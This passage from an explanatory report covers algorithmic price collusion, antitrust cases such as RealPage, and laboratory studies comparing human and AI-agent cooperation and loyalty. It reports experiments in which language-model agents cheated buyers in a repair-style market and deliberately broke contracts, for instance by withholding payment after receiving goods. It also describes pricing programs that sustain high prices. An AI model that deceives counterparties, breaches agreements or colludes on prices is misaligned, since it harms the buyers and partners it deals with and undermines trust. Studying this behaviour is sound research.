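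A shared software supplier creates a greater legal risk because competitors can exchange confidential information through it. The CMA warns that a firm may break the law if it could reasonably expect a price recommendation to draw on a competitor's confidential data, even if nobody has told the firm that it does. The software supplier can also be liable.

RealPage, a US company whose software recommends rents to landlords, is the best-known example. Plaintiffs filed more than 20 lawsuits against it in 2022 and 2023, claiming that landlords used the software to coordinate rents. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, quotes a RealPage executive on the software's role in a 14.5% rent increase in Nashville: "I think it's driving it, quite honestly." That remark supports the claim that the software raised rents, but software could also raise rents without coordination, by correcting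 those that landlords had set too low. In 2024, Calder-Wang and Kim found evidence that apartment pricing software had both harmed competition and made pricing more efficient.

The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024. In November 2025 it proposed a settlement that would bar the software from using competing landlords' confidential data when recommending rents, and would let it train on such data only if the data was at least a year old. Competing landlords could still use the same software.

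In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a US federal appeals court ruled in August 2025 that Las Vegas hotels did not restrain trade merely by licensing the same pricing software. The repricing programs on Amazon seem to fall outside both cases, since The Sling finds no obvious sharing of sensitive data among their users. But their suppliers advertise that the programs "avoid price wars".

California has gone further with Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method used by two or more people that relies on competitors' data, confidential or not, to influence prices. Firms may not use or distribute such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coerce anyone into adopting the price it recommends. The law also makes it harder for defendants to get a case dismissed early. But it would not cover the two coffee-machine shops if each had its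 own program and the programs independently learned to keep prices high.

Whether firms are colluding in the economic sense therefore doesn't determine whether they are breaking the law. Those two shops could be colluding tacitly without doing anything illegal. Landlords who pool confidential data could be breaking the law even if none of them would retaliate against one who cut rents.

### Evidence on lock-in among deployed agents

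No published field study appears to measure whether deployed purchasing agents become locked in to their suppliers. One of the few experiments in which AI agents traded real goods for people is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, the company let its Claude models buy and sell the belongings of 69 employees for a week. The agents negotiated without consulting the employees and made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, for items such as a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

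Anthropic's account does not report whether any two agents dealt with each other more than once. Some probably did, because 69 people form 2,346 possible pairs, and 186 deals spread randomly over them would include about seven repeat deals. A few repeated pairs would therefore not be evidence of loyalty. The items were also mostly one-offs, so agents had no regular orders to place or usual suppliers to leave.

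The experiment does suggest that people may not notice when an agent gets them a poor deal. Anthropic ran three more versions of the market, in which no goods changed hands, and in two of them it randomly gave some participants a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model obtained $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer (the median price was $12). One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one version and the weaker one in the other, 11 preferred the weaker one's results. If owners miss a difference between results they can compare side by side, they could easily miss the extra cost of a supplier that their agent has stopped comparing with others.

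## How people differ in laboratory markets

Two programs that keep prices high pose a new problem only if people in their place would have charged less. Economists test whether they would by paying participants to run small invented firms. The same method shows how people choose suppliers and when they leave them.

### Two sellers sometimes collude, four rarely do

In many of these experiments, participants choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises, which economists call Cournot competition. Producing less than the Nash quantity has the same effect as charging more than the Nash price. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are few and four are many*, compared markets of different sizes in which the same participants met every round. Pairs sometimes colluded. Markets with four or five firms never did, and a few of them produced so much that the price came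 close to cost.

Later experiments mostly had similar results, according to a review in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*. Fonseca and colleagues, for example, found that output became more collusive as the number of firms fell from six to four and from four to two. Waichman and colleagues found more collusion with two firms than with three, but the difference was not significant among participants who were managers.

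Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 periods because an earlier study had found that fierce competition in the first 25 to 50 periods slowly gave way to collusion. Their two-firm markets did become collusive. None of the four-firm markets stayed collusive, and their average output remained above the Nash quantity.

Simulated sellers seem better than people at keeping prices high as the number of firms grows. The Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues and the language models of Keppo and colleagues still kept prices above the competitive level with four firms. But those sellers set prices, not quantities, so the type of market may explain part of the difference.

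People can also keep prices up when they rarely face the same rival twice in a row. In *Price Competition*, Dufwenberg and Gneezy (2000) drew new groups from twelve participants in each of ten rounds, and the seller with the lowest price won the group's whole market. With three or four sellers, prices fell towards the competitive level. With two, they stayed well above it, although a seller had only a 1 in 11 chance of meeting the same rival in the next round. High prices therefore do not prove enforcement, whether the sellers are people or programs.

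### How long a pair stays together

The effect of keeping a partner is easier to isolate in the prisoner's dilemma than in a market. In the usual experiment, a random draw after each round decides whether a pair continues or both players start a new game, normally with somebody else. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 participants from 15 papers.

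The table gives their estimates of how many people cooperate in the first round of a game. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 1.5, and the cooperator loses 0.5.

| Chance of another round | Average length of a game | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 1.1 rounds | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 2 rounds | 55% | 49% | 50% |
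| 89.5% | 9.5 rounds | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners hardly respond to how long the game is likely to last. By the fifteenth game, people who expect a long game are four times as likely to cooperate as those who expect a short one. They have played about 140 rounds by then, at 9.5 rounds per game, whereas Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners needed hundreds of thousands.

The middle row shows why cooperation can fail even when threats could support it. If both players would respond to cheating by never cooperating again, cheating earns no more than cooperating once the chance of another round reaches one third, so at 50% everybody could cooperate. But players don't know what a new partner will do. Suppose the partner is equally likely to cooperate until cheated or to cheat from the start. A player who cooperates until cheated earns 2 with the first kind of partner and loses 0.5 with the second,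 an average of 0.75. A player who always cheats earns 1.5 or 0, which also averages 0.75. About half of experienced participants cooperate in this situation. Dal Bó and Fréchette find high rates of cooperation only where cooperating is still attractive despite this uncertainty.

Changing partners after every round usually makes cooperation harder. *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction* (Duffy and Ochs, 2009) found that fixed pairs learned to cooperate as they gained experience, while people who met a random partner each round did not, even though community enforcement could have sustained cooperation. Camera and Casari (2009) found cooperation among anonymous strangers, but in groups of only four, where a cheater is soon matched with the same victim again.

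People can also cooperate when they see their partner's choices imperfectly, as when a rival seller offers secret discounts. In an experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues that Dal Bó and Fréchette describe, each player received a private signal of the partner's choice that was wrong 10% of the time. Experienced participants cooperated in 61% of first rounds, compared with 65% when they saw the choice exactly. Many waited for two or three bad signals in a row before retaliating. When the signal was wrong 40% of the time, Matsushima and Toyama's participants cooperated in 44% of first rounds, about the rate Dal Bó and Fréchette would expect in a game played only once. Hiding prices might therefore do little to stop human collusion unless it also makes price cuts hard to infer from sales.

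### People and programs in the same market

In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Tobias Werner compared people with Q-learners in the same market and also let the two compete against each other. Other experiments gave one firm a simple scripted program or let participants decide whether to use one.

| Market | Prices compared with a market of people only |
|---|---|
| Two firms, one run by a Q-learner | About as collusive |
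| Two firms, both run by Q-learners | Higher |
| Three firms, one run by a Q-learner | Lower |
| Three firms, most or all run by Q-learners | Can be higher, especially if the people are inexperienced |
| Three firms, one run by a tit-for-tat program | Higher |
| Participants may delegate to a collusive program or override its advice | Lower |

A single program in a three-firm market can push prices either way. Werner's Q-learner made the market more competitive, while Normann and Sternberg (2021), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, found significantly higher prices when one of the three firms used a version of tit-for-tat. In their experiment, uncertainty about whether a program was present had no significant effect on collusion. The firm with the program earned significantly less than its rivals, probably because tit-for-tat responds to a price cut only after the firm has lost some customers.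 Lee's language models that kept prices up often earned less than their rivals for a similar reason.

The last row comes from *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025). In one version, participants could hand pricing over to a self-learning program at the start of each repeated game. In another, the program gave them recommendations they could ignore. They relied on the program more when they could override it. Prices in both versions were lower than when participants had no program, even though the program itself was collusive. Simulations in which every seller uses a program throughout may therefore overstate the danger of collusion where managers still intervene, as some of the German petrol stations' managers may have done.

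In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, people cooperate more than Q-learners do. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) found the largest gaps where cooperating was risky or where threats could not make it worthwhile. This need not contradict Werner's results for two-firm markets. People often cooperate at first when they have no selfish reason to (top row of the earlier table), and that habit matters less where collusion is in both sellers' interest.

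### Relationships that depend on the threat of leaving

*Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2004) reports the best-known experiment on how lasting relationships form between trading partners. Participants played firms and workers. A firm offered a wage and asked for a level of effort, which represented the quality of the work. A worker who accepted then chose how much effort to make. Firms could make an offer to all workers or privately to one. There were more workers than firms, so some workers had no job in each period.

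The researchers compared three versions of the market. In the first, they enforced the agreed effort. In the second, workers could do less than they had promised, but everyone kept the same identification number, so firms could find a good worker again. In the third, effort was again unenforceable, but the numbers changed every period, so nobody could return to a past partner on purpose.

When the researchers enforced effort, firms mostly made public offers and did not care who accepted them, and most deals were one-off. When they did not enforce effort but traders could recognise each other, most trade began with private offers, and many pairs kept trading for a long time. Firms shared the gains with their workers and stopped hiring those who had done poor work. Effort was much higher than in the version with changing numbers.

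The generous pay makes the threat of dismissal effective. Suppose good work costs a worker 10 per period and a worker without a job earns 5. At a wage of 15, a worker who does good work keeps 5, the same as a worker without a job, so slacking off saves 10 and losing the job costs nothing. At a wage of 35, the worker keeps 25. Slacking off still saves 10 once, but being dismissed for it costs 20 in every period without a job.

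These firms kept workers who did well and dropped those who didn't, so they were loyal but not locked in. They also had reason to pay more than a stranger would have accepted. But the market had become a set of separate pairs, and a newcomer with a better offer could struggle to get a first chance.

### Commitment beyond the payoffs

Uncertainty about quality is enough to make people commit to a partner. Kollock (1994) had participants trade goods whose quality the buyer either knew in advance or discovered only after buying. Buyers and sellers formed more lasting relationships when quality was uncertain. *Trust and Partner Selection in Social Networks* (Boero, Bravo and Squazzoni, 2010) attributes this to the difficulty of judging whether a stranger is trustworthy, which makes a familiar partner more attractive. It also cites similar patterns outside the laboratory among investment bankers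 and in alliances between firms.

In experiments by Yamagishi and colleagues (1998) in the US and Japan, uncertainty again led people to commit to a partner, but those who generally trusted others did so less often than sceptics. Sceptics seem to rely on a steady partner instead of trusting strangers.

Other evidence suggests that people stay with partners for reasons besides safety and profit. Back (2010) asked participants in the Netherlands, China and the US to play artists selling paintings to computer-simulated collectors. Artists preferred collectors who had shown commitment to them early on, even after Back accounted for material benefits and for the reduction in uncertainty. This is a bias towards existing partners, but it falls short of lock-in.

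Boero and colleagues ran an experiment with 108 students who met a new anonymous partner in each of ten rounds. One player could send the other up to 10 units, which the experimenters tripled, and the other could return any amount. Senders gave 3.48 and got back 2.79 on average, so they lost money by trusting. The researchers then simulated agents that behaved like these students. Giving the agents fixed partners hardly changed the results, but letting them drop bad partners and find new ones greatly increased cooperation. However, the students never played with a partner they would meet again, so the simulation could not capture how people behave when they know they will meet again.

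### Language models in a market with better-informed sellers

When a mechanic recommends an expensive repair, most customers cannot tell whether they need it. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, recreated this situation with copies of GPT-5.1. Four buyers could choose among four sellers in each of 16 rounds. Each buyer had a small or a large problem with equal probability and did not know which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed both. A solved problem was worth 10 to the buyer, and staying out of the market paid 1.60.

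Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) ran nearly the same market with people, except that their sellers could earn 1.60 by staying out. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for anonymous sellers and the second is for sellers that buyers could recognise.

| | People | GPT-5.1 with no stated goal | GPT-5.1 sellers told to maximise their own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers per active seller | 1.54 / 1.54 | 3.03 / 3.10 | 3.19 / 2.70 |
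| Average price paid | 5.35 / 5.80 | 4.66 / 4.63 | 3.95 / 4.11 |
| Large problems given the cheap treatment | 73% / 64% | 100% / 87% | 100% / 100% |
| Buyers charged the high price for the cheap treatment | 79% / 62% | 62% / 100% | 99% / 95% |

The models crowded around one seller just as much when they could not recognise sellers from earlier rounds, so loyalty cannot be the reason. Erlei and Meub attribute the crowding to low prices. People spread out about as evenly as four buyers choosing at random, which gives an average of 1.56 buyers per active seller. They could still have been loyal, with each returning to a different seller.

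The model buyers also kept dealing with sellers that cheated them. A buyer who always receives the cheap treatment can expect to earn 5 minus the price. At the average price of 4.11, this is 0.89, much less than the 1.60 from staying out, yet nearly all buyers entered the market after the first few rounds. Sellers were therefore unlikely to lose customers by cheating, and their honesty depended on their instructions instead. When Erlei and Meub told them to care about fairness or the joint payoff, they gave the cheap treatment for no more than 6% of large problems, though those told to care about the joint payoff lost money on average.

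It is unclear whether model buyers are better off when they can recognise sellers. When sellers were self-interested, recognition was accompanied by a fall in buyers' average income from 2.50 to 0.87 per round. When sellers had no stated goal, it was accompanied by a rise from 1.61 to 2.87. Some groups of buyers may have been luckier with their problems than others. If half the problems had been small, as the rules specify, the recorded prices and cheating would imply a fall of only about 1.2 to 1.1 in the first case and a rise from 0.6 to 1.1 in the second.

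### Responding to trust and keeping contracts

People adjust quickly to how a partner treats them. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) compared three language models with 82 women who had played a similar trust game for six rounds with the same partner. When a receiver returned 10 percentage points more of the available money, a human sender raised the share sent in the next round by about 14 points. ChatGPT-4 raised it by 0.3 points, while Bard and Claude lowered it by 0.5 and 2.3 points.

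These models date from late 2023 and early 2024, and the researchers had each one play both sides of several games within a single chat. A model that writes both players' moves may never respond to the other player as someone else, so the result is weak evidence about current agents that deal with a separate counterparty.

Newer models respond to a breach, but they also commit breaches themselves. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol carry out catering contracts over 11 weeks of alternating payments and deliveries. The models had instructions to maximise their payoff. One type of scripted counterparty kept to the contract until the model broke it, then stopped cooperating.

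As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment after receiving all the goods. It earned about 6% more than a rule-keeping program. Among suppliers, Claude broke the contract first in 42% of games, GPT in 29%, Gemini in 16% and the rule-keeping program in 3%. Making the contracts easier to fulfil did not reduce breaches. A preliminary analysis of the models' written reasoning classed 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the suppliers' as deliberate.

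If the counterparty broke the contract first, the models stopped cooperating in 90–100% of games, although Claude was slow to stop when it was the supplier and lost money. Telling the models not to break contracts first, or telling them they would deal with the same party again, greatly reduced breaches. The models can take future dealings into account, much as experienced people do in the prisoner's dilemma. Sajja and Zimmermann did not test people, so their experiment cannot show whether the models are less reliable than human contractors with the same incentives.

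### Where people and agents differ

The last column of this table gives the basis for each comparison. "Like conditions" means that people and agents faced nearly the same task.

| | People | Agents | Basis for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why they stay | Uncertain quality, a useful threat of leaving, some attachment | Past payoffs for Q-learners; early choices or low prices for language models | Inferred across studies |
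| What they do after a betrayal | Trust less; if signals are unclear, often wait for another bad one | Older language models hardly adjusted; newer ones usually stop cooperating | Like conditions for older models; unknown for newer ones |
| Whether behaviour carries over to a new partner | Often, if they expect the new relationship to last | Rarely for Q-learners that react to a rival's price; more often for language models | Inferred across studies |
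| What loss of memory does | Untested | Often ends joint behaviour among language models | Unknown |
| How much they explore | Varies from person to person | Language models often settle after a few tries | Unknown |

People and Q-learners seem to differ most when they meet a new partner. After fourteen games, an estimated 81% of people in long games cooperate with a new partner in the first round, because they have learned that cooperation pays in this kind of game. Q-learners trained against one rival usually lose their high profits when they meet a stranger. The language models that waived a rule in Cahyono's experiments were more like people in this respect, since those that kept their memory often went on accepting work from a newcomer.

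Researchers can hide a partner's identity from a person, though they cannot erase the person's memory of that partner. In the service market, when buyers could not recognise sellers, the share of large problems that got the cheap treatment rose by 9 percentage points among people and by 13 among models with no stated goal. This similarity is weak evidence about the effects of memory loss itself, because both people and models still remembered what had happened to them in earlier rounds.

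It is unclear whether people explore more or less than language models do. Some buyers at the Marseille fish market bought almost everything from one seller while others shopped around, and how much language models explore varies with their prompts. Researchers could compare people and models directly by secretly improving a supplier that each had neglected and seeing whether they switch to it.
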